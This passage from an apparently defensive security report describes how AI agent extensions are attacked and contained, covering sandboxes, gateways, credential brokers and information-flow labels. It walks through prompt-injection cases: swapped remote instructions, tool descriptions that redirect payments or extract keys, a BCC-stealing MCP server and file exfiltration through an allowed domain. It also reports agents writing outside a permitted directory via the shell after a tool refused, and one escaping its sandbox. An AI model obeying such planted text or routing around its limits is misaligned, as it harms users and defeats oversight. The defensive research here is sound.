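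*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single comparison in which the agent identifies the code it actually fetched and stops unless it matches the pin. Anthropic added a fix in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI added one in Codex 0.146.0. As of September 21, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google had said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. GitHub responded that its own site rejects labels that imitate hashes. But the researchers noted that Copilot also supports projects hosted elsewhere (ilsoftware.it, *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*).

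AIR sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound serious. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR's figures on how often attackers take over honest projects have less support. It counts 925 hijacked skills in active use, affecting 134,000 agents.

### Instructions fetched from a remote address

A hash covers only the files in the package. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026) describes how AIR showed in June 2026 that an attacker could exploit this. AIR published a skill that offered to build a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The skill told the agent to set up Stitch by following the documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. At first the address led to the real documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill as safe. Once people had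 installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

The skill's own files did not have to change, so a pin would not have stopped the attack even if the agent had checked it properly. A careful reader might also have missed the attack. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the main file and found no malicious line. Like this skill, good skills tell agents to consult current documentation and install what they need. The only problem was that the address belonged to AIR instead of Google.

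AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) recommends skepticism, because nobody else has confirmed the number and AIR was about to launch a marketplace for reviewed skills. But the weakness doesn't depend on the number. The Next Web notes that Anthropic warns in its documentation about skills that fetch outside content.

The simplest remedy is to copy the linked page into the package during the review, so that the hash covers it too. The copy will become outdated, but the team can replace it when it next reviews the skill. If the agent needs the live page, the reviewer should at least confirm who controls the address.

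A list of permitted addresses also helps. The invoice extension can connect only to the mail provider, so it can't fetch a page from anywhere else. But AgentManifest covers only MCP servers, and a skill typically has the agent fetch pages with the agent's own tools, so for skills the limit has to apply to the agent itself.

The same problem is worse with remote MCP servers because the team has no package to pin. The host can hash the tool descriptions and compare the hash each time it connects. That check would have detected the replaced descriptions in the WhatsApp attack, but it can't detect a change in the server's code.

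### When to ask for approval again

Any update changes the hash, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake. If the host asked the user about every update, users would soon approve them without reading. The host can ask less often by comparing the manifests of the old and new versions. If the new version needs no new capabilities, the user's permissions can stay as they are, and only a reviewer has to look at the changed code. If it adds a capability, the host should keep the old version until the user approves the addition.

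For example, an update to the invoice extension that adds "run commands" should prompt a question to the finance team. But an update that secretly copies each invoice to a second email address needs no new capability, so only the reviewer could catch it.

Pinning also delays fixes. A team that had pinned the Git server to a version before 2026.1.14 would have kept the flaw until someone approved the update. Whoever manages the pins therefore has to follow security announcements and be able to approve an urgent fix quickly.

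Removing an extension from a marketplace does not uninstall existing copies. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the malicious skills that Zenity Labs had identified, but TechRadar reports that users who had already installed them must delete them by hand. A team that has recorded the hash and install locations of every version it approved can find the affected copies without searching every computer.

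## Enforcing the grant at the operating system and at the tool call

A team can enforce a grant in several places, and the information available differs at each. When the invoice extension saves an attachment, the operating system receives a request to open a file at a certain path. Nothing in the request indicates that the file is an invoice or that anyone asked for it. A gateway receives the tool's name and arguments instead.

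| Place | Information available | Possible rule for the invoice extension | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | File paths, network addresses, system functions | Write only in the shared directory | The purpose of an action and the user behind it |
| Outgoing network proxy | The destination, and sometimes the full web request | Connect only to the mail provider | Files on the computer |
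| Credential broker | Each use of a password or key | Read only one mail folder | Actions that need no password |
| Gateway | The tool, its arguments and the caller | Refuse a call that names another directory | Whatever the code does without a tool call |

### Sandboxes

Programs reach files and the network by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox restricts these calls or gives the program something other than the host's kernel to call. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by where their boundary lies.

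Many sandboxes leave the program on the host's own kernel. Landlock, a Linux feature, lets any process limit its own access to files and the network, even without administrator rights (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). Seccomp, another Linux feature, blocks system calls by type. A host could start the invoice server under Landlock rules that allow only the shared directory and one network port, and add a seccomp filter that blocks system calls a mail program never uses. A container combines several kernel features to give a program its own view of the file system, the network and other running programs. With all three, a flaw in the shared kernel can expose the whole computer.

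A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a malicious program inside it would also have to break through the software that runs the machine. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts faster. Cloud providers such as Amazon use microVMs to run untrusted code from customers.

WebAssembly puts the boundary in a language runtime, which runs the extension's code and gives it only the functions the host provides. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes IronClaw, an agent that runs tools this way and gives them access only to the workspace. This isolation covers the tools IronClaw calls directly, but not MCP servers.

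Speed is one reason to choose a lighter sandbox. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox built from Landlock and seccomp that starts a command in about 6 milliseconds. The paper gives about 100 milliseconds for a Firecracker microVM and about 300 for a Docker container run without administrator rights. The difference matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, but very little for an MCP server that starts once and runs all day. The paper leaves kernel flaws out of its threat model and still recommends a microVM where hostile programs from different customers share a machine.

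Sandlock can also hold a program's file changes in a separate layer until someone accepts or discards them. For files, this provides the compensating action Povey required.

Many people run coding agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users used one. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's own network and university, so the share among all users could be quite different.

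### Network proxies and credential brokers

A list of permitted network addresses is often too coarse. Wang and Zheng point out that an attacker may be reachable through the same address as a legitimate service. A proxy, a program that relays all outgoing traffic, can apply narrower rules. For example, it could let the invoice extension download messages from the mail provider but block requests to change the mailbox's forwarding settings. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy for MCP, with rules for specific web addresses and access methods.

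Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can apply such detailed rules only if the sandboxed program accepts a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt its requests. Otherwise the proxy can check little more than the destination. The sandbox also has to block every other route to the network, or the extension can bypass the proxy.

Passwords need separate treatment because they also work outside the sandbox. If the invoice extension receives the mail password in an environment variable, it could email the password to its author, who could then use the mailbox from another computer. Extensions that run without a sandbox may also be able to take each other's passwords. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* that under three major coding agents, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including any access keys in them.

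A credential broker keeps the password away from the extension. The extension sends the broker a request without a password, and the broker checks the request against the grant, adds the password and forwards the request to the mail provider. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* describes one such design, CapSeal, as a trusted broker that restricts how a secret can be used and ties its use to a session.

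If the broker can interpret the provider's requests, it can also limit the extension to one mail folder, which the manifest could not do. Once the team withdraws the grant, the extension has no password to misuse. Until then, a malicious extension can still use the broker to send any email the grant allows.

### Why a gateway can't replace a sandbox

A gateway has information that the operating system lacks. It can compare the requested action with the caller's grant, whereas an ordinary firewall can't interpret a tool call, as Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematization of Knowledge*. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, propose a gateway as the single point for enforcing an organization's controls. All three work for companies, including MintMCP, so they may have a commercial interest in the idea. Their controls also include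 a sandbox, which is necessary when a server runs locally.

A gateway can check every message between the host and a local MCP server, but it can't check the server's system calls, which go straight to the kernel. If the agent asks for the total of one invoice, the server could return the correct total and also copy the user's private keys. The gateway would record one ordinary call, and only a limit on the server process itself could stop the copying.

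With a remote server, the situation is reversed, because the team can't put a sandbox around it and has to rely on the gateway.

A skill has no boundary of its own, because the agent itself carries out the skill's instructions. If the agent may read the payroll directory for some other task, an invoice skill can have it read that directory too. Only a skill's bundled scripts can run in a separate sandbox, so NemoClaw, another system covered in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, runs the whole agent inside one. This protects the rest of the computer, but every skill in that agent still shares the same access.

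Giving the skill to a sub-agent, a second agent that the first one starts, doesn't solve this by default. Li, Huang and colleagues found that in all 45 of their runs, a sub-agent could write outside the working directory if and only if its parent could. The team would have to start a separate agent for invoices, with a narrower sandbox and its own accounts.

The same experiments show that an agent can bypass a check built into one tool by using another. In a mode that skips approval prompts, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the working directory, but the agent's command line had no such limit. When a real model was asked to write a file outside that directory, it did so through the command line in all five runs, in four of them only after the file tool had refused. The file was harmless, and no attacker prompted the model to use the command line.

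### AgentBox step by step

AgentBox, the enforcement component of *AgentBound*, puts each MCP server in its own Docker container. The server's code doesn't have to change. For the invoice extension, the process would work like this:

1. The agent reads the manifest and asks the user to approve the concrete permissions: the shared directory, the mail provider's address and the variable that holds the mail password.
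2. AgentBox makes the shared directory available inside the container as a mount, which can be read-only or read-write. The user's other files are absent from the container.
3. It sets the approved environment variable in the container and leaves out the rest.
4. A start-up program inside the container downloads and installs the server from a public package registry.
5. The program looks up the numerical network addresses of the approved hosts and adds them to the container's firewall as permitted destinations.
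6. The firewall blocks all other traffic.

The fourth step probably leaves a gap, because some packages run code during installation, when the network is still open and the container may already have access to the shared directory and password. A team could avoid this by installing the package in advance, in a container without access to the directory or password.

The fifth step has side effects. AgentBox looks up each address only once, so an attacker gains nothing by later redirecting the host's name to another machine. But the connection fails if the mail provider changes address during a session. The firewall also permits every service that shares the provider's address, a weakness of address lists that a proxy can fix.

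AgentBox has fine-grained controls for files, environment variables and network destinations, the kinds of access that servers need most often. On Linux and macOS it can also control a container's access to a camera or microphone, but it can only grant full access or none.

Wang and Zheng suggest that a server could start each tool call as a separate process with its own limits, so that its tools don't all have the same permissions. Because the server has to set this up itself, the separation would limit the damage from bugs in a benign server but offer little protection against a malicious one.

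### Which attacks AgentBox stopped

In the first test, Bühler and colleagues wrote a malicious server that tried to steal an SSH key, a secret file that lets its owner log in to other computers. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With only the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With the full sandbox, it couldn't read the key. Blocking only the network doesn't fully protect the key, because the server could still return it to the agent as the result of a tool call.

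They then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections:

| Result | Servers | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 8 | Contacted unapproved addresses, or tried to reach files or run commands outside the permissions |
| Partly stopped | 1 | Combined several attacks, some of which only changed a tool's output |
| Not stopped | 5 | Stayed within the permissions, or manipulated only the model |

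AgentBox's sandbox stopped one attack by a weather server that had been harmless when the user approved it. After the third call, the server changed its tool description to include instructions for the agent to read a system configuration file and extract access keys. But AgentBox restricts MCP servers, not the agent, so an agent with its own tool for reading files might have followed those instructions and read the file directly.

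The failures are few but serious. One server's only stated function was to tell the time, but its description instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, which a different, legitimate server then carried out. The payment went through a permitted server to a permitted network address, and only the recipient was wrong. Another server let an attacker insert commands into its database queries. The server needed database access to function, so the sandbox allowed the connection.

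The proportion stopped, 8 of 14, is weak evidence about attacks in general because it depends on which attacks the collections include. The conditions were also favorable because the researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the servers by hand during the tests.

AgentBox adds little delay. For five servers on two computers, it added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to start-up, not counting the download. Once a server was running, reading or writing a file, reading a variable, or fetching a web page took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.3 milliseconds longer on Linux.

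### Eight rules for checking a tool call

The cryptocurrency attack would have required a check on the arguments of the call. Liu, in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tests a set of such checks. The study, revised in November 2026, defines eight invariants, which are rules that must hold for every call no matter what the model has read:

| | Invariant | Example for the invoice extension |
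|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text can't grant permission | An email stating that "finance approved this" changes nothing |
| 2 | An approval counts only if the grant covers the action | Clicking "allow" can't authorize mail to an unlisted destination |
| 3 | The check applies to the resource the tool will actually use | Labeling a payroll file as an invoice doesn't help |
| 4 | A grant belongs to a particular caller | Another team's agent can't use it |
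| 5 | A grant covers specific functions and resources, and can expire or be withdrawn | Permission to file invoices doesn't include deleting them |
| 6 | An explicit data transfer needs permission for both source and destination | Personal data can't go to a destination that doesn't accept it |
| 7 | Each refusal leaves a record tied to that request | An investigator can find out why a payment failed |
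| 8 | Protocol details and approvals apply to the current request, and an approval works once | Approving one payment doesn't authorize a second |

Liu compared several configurations on 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. The weaker configuration resembles what a cautious team might assemble without a grant system. It scans tool descriptions and content for suspicious text, checks who owns a resource, asks for approval of risky actions and keeps logs. The scans only give warnings, and the simulated operator approves every request.

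Two other configurations enforce all eight invariants. The first, HCP, is a central runtime that tracks grants, data and tasks. The second splits enforcement between a gateway, which checks the caller and the approval, and the service behind it, which identifies the actual resource and compares it with the grant.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded (of 18) | Workflows completed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
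| No checks on execution | 18 | 25 |
| Scans, approvals and logs | 11 | 24 |
| The same, but the description scan blocks | 9 | 23 |
| The same, but the content scan blocks | 9 | 22 |
| The same, but the operator declines risky actions | 3 | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway and service | 0 | 25 |

The weaker configuration could be made safer only by giving up useful work. When the operator declined every risky action, 11 of the 25 workflows failed, and three attacks still succeeded (one test was inconclusive). Even with approvals, the ownership check refused a user who had permission to read someone else's note. The enforcing designs allowed that read because they checked the grant.

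Liu also removed 16 checks from HCP, one at a time, and reran all the cases. Nine of the removals let at least one new attack through. Removing the comparison with the grant let through the most, with six. Six of the other seven checks mattered in separate tests designed for them, such as one where a request changed after it was approved. Removing the seventh, the audit records, let no new attacks through because the records only give the team evidence and don't block anything.

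Liu defined the invariants, wrote the cases and built both enforcing systems, and a script issued every attack in this part of the study. The perfect scores therefore show that the checks work as designed, but not how well they would stop an attacker who looks for gaps. The agreement between HCP and the gateway suggests a team can get the same protection without a central runtime.

Both systems also trust the host, its method of identifying callers, the approval channel and the adapters. An adapter is code that connects the system to a tool and must correctly report which resource the tool will use. A malicious adapter could report the shared directory and write somewhere else. HCP runs adapters in its own process without a sandbox, so a malicious one could even alter the grants. AgentBox addresses this weakness because its file limits hold even if the server misreports what it is doing.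 But AgentBox can't distinguish callers or check approvals, so a team that doesn't trust an extension's code needs both kinds of control.

### Refusals on live tasks

To measure how often enforcement interferes with a real model, which scripted workflows can't show, Liu ran two models on 24 tasks from AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a set of simulated email, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks.

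OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol never attempted an attacker's goal, although the attack text reached it in 141 of 144 sessions. DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-pro achieved four such goals without enforcement, including a transfer of money to the attacker. With enforcement it achieved none, and the two enforcement systems blocked all ten calls aimed at those goals, as one would expect of a fixed rule. These numbers are too small to show a statistically significant difference in how often attacks succeed.

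The two systems also refused 40 calls unrelated to any attack. In 13 sessions, the model failed a task under enforcement that it had completed without enforcement. A follow-up with 24 new tasks and three other models gives a clearer estimate of how enforcement affects task completion. With no attack present, the models completed 68 of 69 scored sessions (about 99%) without enforcement, 60 of 68 (about 88%) with the gateway and 59 of 67 (about 88%) with HCP.

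The cause was mainly how Liu wrote the grants, which allowed all reads but required each write to match the target details in AgentDojo's own solution to the task. In the first set of tasks, most of the refused calls that weren't part of an attack differed from that solution in a date, time, title or channel name. Liu re-examined 241 refused writes from both sets and found only one that was clearly equivalent to the reference action. More tolerant matching that ignored differences in date format, city names and capitalization would have allowed none of the 241. Allowing everything would have let four more attacks succeed.

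Some of the refused writes may have been acceptable, since a user might be happy with a different meeting title. A team can reduce such refusals by restricting only the details that affect safety. For example, the invoice extension's grant should specify the directory and mail provider but can leave the file name to the model.

These checks add negligible delay. The gateway added at most 0.1 milliseconds to a file copy that took 2.3 milliseconds, and HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds. For comparison, gpt-6.1-sol took 4.6 seconds to answer a typical request.

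### Sensitive text in an ordinary argument

Checking each call against a grant doesn't control what the permitted calls contain. Suppose the agent reads the company's bank balance in a message and then puts the balance in the body of an email. The grant covers both reading the message's folder and sending mail through the email provider. The balance is an ordinary argument to the send call, and nothing marks it as sensitive.

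Liu confirmed this with real MCP servers in an isolated network. HCP and the gateway both let a secret go to a permitted file or web address, as if there had been no checks. The sixth invariant didn't help because it covers only explicit transfers, in which the agent asks the system to move labeled data.

Liu tried two remedies. A session budget restricts where the agent may send anything after it has read sensitive data. A sealed read gives the agent a handle, or reference, instead of the text. The agent can pass the handle on but not open it, and the system delivers the text only to destinations permitted to receive it.

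| Situation | Check on each call | Session budget | Sealed read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent forwards a secret it has just read | Leaks | Blocked | Blocked |
| It sends an unrelated note after reading a secret | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| It already knows the secret from elsewhere | Leaks | Blocked | Leaks |
| The secret has no label or the wrong one | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |

The session budget enforces a stricter rule than the team wants, as Schneider's account of information flow predicts. It blocks the leak by refusing almost everything that would leave the session afterwards, whatever the content. Sealed reads are more precise, but they hide the text from the agent, so it can't use the contents. In Liu's tests, the system even refused to display a classified note to a user who was entitled to see it. An invoice extension could file a sealed attachment, but the agent would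 have to open the invoice to find the total.

All of these methods depend on someone labeling the data correctly. Labeling is feasible for a few known sources, such as a payroll database, but much harder for a mailbox where any message might contain a secret.

### How enforcement fails

The most ordinary cause of failure is a wrong setting. A container protects only what its configuration keeps outside it, and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, covers containers whose owners gave them access to the host's directories or to the container software. A setting can also become wrong over time, as in the NSA's example of a weather server that someone deploys without restrictions and later reuses for sensitive data.

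A simple precaution is to test whether the sandbox blocks forbidden actions before relying on it. Wang and Zheng ran ten such checks on Sandlock, such as reading a file outside the grant and connecting to an unlisted host, along with permitted actions that had to keep working. All ten passed.

Other failures happen when mediation is incomplete and an action takes a path that the control doesn't cover. A single helper program outside the sandbox can undo the protection, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. The agent can also connect two extensions that are each properly confined. Even if the invoice server has no network access, it can return text to the agent, which can pass that text to a browser extension that has network access. For this reason, Errico and colleagues warn that network isolation between servers gives limited protection when one agent uses several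 of them.

A control is also weak if the program it restricts can change the control's settings. Li, Huang and colleagues found that all three coding agents could write to their own settings files when run without approval prompts. They did not test whether the agents then adopted the changes. Even so, the file that defines a sandbox should be somewhere the agent can't write.

Finally, the sandbox itself may have a flaw. AgentBox depends on Docker and the Linux kernel, and a gateway depends on its own code. The NSA advises caution with security proxies designed for MCP because they are still at an early stage. Capable agents may find such flaws without help from a malicious extension. Prasakis cites a case in which an OpenAI agent system escaped its sandbox by exploiting a series of vulnerabilities and reached the internet.

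*MCP-38* recommends installing updates promptly and using several layers of isolation, so that an extension can't escape through a single flaw. It also recommends monitoring for unexpected system calls and attempts to open forbidden files. Even when the sandbox blocks these, they may be the first evidence that an extension is malicious.

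## Harm an extension can do within its permissions

Enforcement stops only actions outside the grant, so it can't stop a harmful action that the grant allows. For this reason, AgentBox didn't stop the time server that redirected cryptocurrency payments, and Liu's checks didn't stop a secret from being sent to a permitted web address. A narrower grant rules out some of these actions, but an extension is rarely worth installing if it can't send anything, change anything or read anything confidential.

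### Four kinds of permitted harm

| Kind of harm | Example with the invoice extension | Why the grant allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient at an allowed service | It mails invoices to its author through the team's mail provider | The grant names the provider but not the recipients |
| Wrong content to an allowed destination | It sends one supplier's prices to another supplier | The team corresponds with both |
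| Harmful change to data it may edit | It replaces the March invoices with blank files | Filing requires write access |
| Misuse of another extension | Its tool description tells the agent to pay a new account through a banking extension | The banking extension may make payments |

Finer permissions do little to prevent harmful changes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a folder setting that lets an agent read and write files but not delete them, an option AgentManifest lacks. An extension with this access could still overwrite an invoice with a blank page.

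In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how easily an attacker can make an agent misuse tools it already has. They connected four models, including GPT-5, to ten real MCP servers with 122 sensitive tools, and inserted attack instructions while the agents worked on ordinary tasks. The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average. Attacks meant to tamper with the user's workspace, such as by mislabeling unfinished tasks, succeeded 73% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and how the agent planned its work. The agents' only defense was the models' own judgment, and newer models can do much better, as gpt-6.1-sol did in Liu's tests.

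### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025 Koi Security found what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use, a package named "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other software, had published the code of its own MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. The package's developer had no connection to Postmark and had copied this code.

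The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the blind-copy field of every email the server sent. When the agent asked the server to send an email, the email still arrived and the server reported success.

The number of people affected is unclear. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17, and that the package had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi Security, which sells a product that blocks such packages, reports 1,500 downloads a week. Its estimate that about 300 organizations used the package is based on a guess that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but copies already installed kept working.

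Suppose the finance team had run this server in a sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark, and had recorded every tool call at a gateway. Three records would then exist:

| Record | Contents | Evidence of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox's network log | Connections to Postmark | None |
| The agent's or gateway's log | The recipient and text that the agent supplied, and a result reporting success | None |
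| Postmark's message record | All recipients of each email, including blind copies | The developer's address |

The sandbox would not have blocked anything, because Postmark's own machines delivered the stolen copies. The gateway would have missed the theft because the server added the extra recipient after receiving the call. Herkos' *The malicious server*, the documentation for a tool that inspects MCP traffic, acknowledges that such a tool would have had nothing to inspect.

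The mail provider's record contains the evidence, but someone has to look for it. According to Postmark's *Messages API*, a customer can retrieve the blind-copy recipients of each email and search for a particular recipient. To detect the theft, the team would have had to compare recipients, not just the number of emails and tool calls, because Postmark counts an email to several people as one message. Postmark deletes these records after 45 days by default, so the earliest evidence would have disappeared around November 1.

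A proxy that decrypts the server's traffic could have prevented the theft by refusing any email whose recipients differ from those in the tool call. This would have enforced a narrower permission than "send mail through Postmark". But the rule's author would have had to think of checking the blind-copy field.

### Data that left through an approved domain

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can connect only to listed addresses. The list has to include Anthropic's own service, api.anthropic.com, because Cowork doesn't work without it.

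Someone outside the company reported an attack that used this address. The attacker put a file in the user's working folder that contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

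Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its service. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, and blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. It has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

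Anthropic concludes that putting an address on such a list permits everything a program can do there. Because the invoice extension is allowed to contact the mail provider, it is also allowed to log in to any mailbox there. If the extension's author has a mailbox there, the extension could log in with the author's password and save invoices in it as drafts. A credential broker wouldn't prevent this unless it also rejected every password except the team's.

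The fix covers only code inside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers outside the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer, so traffic from a server like postmark-mcp would not pass through the new proxy. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which servers to allow.

Monitoring would not have helped much either. Anthropic says that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorized request. The virtual machine also prevented customers' security software from inspecting what happened inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but it says this is not equivalent to live monitoring.

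### Labels that follow the data

A system checks each action separately against an address list or a grant. Information-flow control also tracks the data that an action uses. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a system that labels each piece of data, passes the labels on to anything derived from it, and checks them before each tool call.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If a text combines x and y, only people on both lists may read it:

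readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The system can then require that actions with serious consequences not depend on untrusted data, and that data go only to people allowed to read it.

Nobody can reliably determine which parts of a language model's input influenced its output, so a cautious system gives the output the labels of everything the model has read. Once an ordinary agent has read one untrusted email, the system treats all of the agent's later actions as untrusted.

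Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, address this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a program before it reads anything else (Girrens and Wang, 2026, *SPA*). A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but it can't call tools or change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has rules about which values it accepts.

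Fides, which Costa and colleagues built, still lets the agent choose its actions one at a time. It stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a second model answer a question about the contents. If the answer can only be yes or no, the attacker controls at most one bit of what the planning model reads.

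### A payment with labels

This example extends one from Girrens and Wang. As before, the finance team has added payments to the grant. The user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from Acme, a supplier, and email Acme a confirmation. The team keeps suppliers' account numbers in a register that only two managers can edit.

| Data | Trusted | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | Finance team |
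| Acme's account number in the register | Yes | Finance team, Acme |
| The total on Acme's invoice | No | Finance team, Acme |
| The account number on Acme's invoice | No | Finance team, Acme |
| A price quoted by Bolt, another supplier | No | Finance team, Bolt |

The team sets two rules. A payment must go to a trusted account number, although an amount below a limit may come from the invoice. An email may go only to people who are allowed to read everything in it.

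1. One model plans the payment and the confirmation from the user's request, without reading the invoice.
2. A second model extracts the total from the invoice, and the system labels the total as untrusted.
3. If the payment uses the account number on the invoice, the system refuses it. If it uses the number in the register, the payment goes through.
4. The confirmation includes the total, which Acme may read, so the system sends it.
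5. If the confirmation also mentions Bolt's price, only the finance team may read the combined text, and the system refuses to send it to Acme.

The labels also have to persist if the agent saves data for later. In Girrens and Wang's version, the agent retrieves an invoice with an attacker's account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". Their system, SPA, stores the label with the saved data, so the account number is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday.

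### Tasks lost to label checks

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against Fides with label checks. The benchmark counted three successes against Fides, but the researchers excluded them after checking them by hand. They had also labeled every data field used in any AgentDojo attack as untrusted, so the result shows how Fides performs when the labels are right.

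These checks greatly reduced the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks completed (%) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four areas, task completion fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for Fides. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables, and Fides did better with a stronger model, o1. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids. Invoice work has the same problem, since the amount to pay comes from outside the company.

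A year later, SPA still showed this tradeoff. It plans all its actions before running any tool and checks the labels across the whole plan. With these checks, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0%, but the task completion rate fell from 53% to 29%. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to plans that passed untrusted tool results to more sensitive actions.

### Labels at the gateway

CaMeL and Fides require changes to the agent, but newer systems put the checks in a gateway that a team can add to an existing agent. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents SAMOS, which labels each tool as high or low confidentiality and keeps one label for the whole session. In its main example, an attacker posts a request in a public GitHub project that tells the agent to publish the contents of private projects. Once the agent has read the post, SAMOS blocks it from reading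 private projects. This would also block a developer who legitimately wants the agent to use private code to fix a publicly reported bug. The paper gives no figures for how many attacks SAMOS stops or how many legitimate tasks it blocks.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach a budget to each piece of data, which is the set of places it may still go. When a tool combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the output's budget is

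B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Here Pass(t) is the largest budget that tool t may give its output. Suppose an agent summarizes a salary spreadsheet together with public data on industry pay. The agent may display the salaries on the user's screen but not email them, while it may display or email the public data. It can therefore display the summary but not email it. Passing the summary through more tools can't restore the permission to email it, although an authorized person can approve a specific exception.

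Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attacks and 26 legitimate tasks. ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%. The models still completed 96–100% of the legitimate tasks. Most of the remaining attacks involved scripts or the command line, where data can move without passing through the gateway.

ChainCaps appears to lose much less useful work than Fides or SPA, but Jiang and colleagues wrote their own tasks, so the figures aren't comparable. On a harder set of legitimate tasks, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45%, or 20% if it cleared the session's restrictions between tasks. The results also depended heavily on the manifests that describe each tool. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the manifests, but with naive manifests it blocked only 27.3% of attacks and let half of the legitimate tasks finish.

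Some products have begun to support labels. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add them to the GitHub MCP server, which can now mark content from public projects as untrusted and content from private ones as private. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent has an experimental feature that blocks the agent from posting publicly once it has read both kinds of content. This is less strict than SAMOS, because the agent can still combine the two as long as it doesn't publish the result. But the feature covers only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other MCP servers.

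### Removing labels safely

Labels tend to spread until they block most of what an agent does, which researchers call label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents to test how much dividing up the work and tools differently would help. Spreading the work over more agents reduced the share of tool calls affected by a sensitive label, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents. For the finance team, this suggests using a separate agent for payroll. But even the ideal arrangement left many calls affected, and adding agents created more connections to monitor. The simulation used no language models, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

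The alternative is to remove or override some labels. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which releases restricted data under a policy, from endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. In the payment example, the rule that accepts an amount from the invoice is an endorsement. Each exception gives an attacker some influence, here over any payment below the limit.

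A system could also avoid adding unnecessary labels. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a model's output and keeps only their labels. On AgentDojo, it removed more of the unnecessary labels than any of seven other methods, the best of which removed 38.3%. No attack got past the integrity rule, and *Sightline* kept the labels on almost all the data that attacks used. This is still a weaker guarantee than a fixed rule gives, because its estimates can be wrong.

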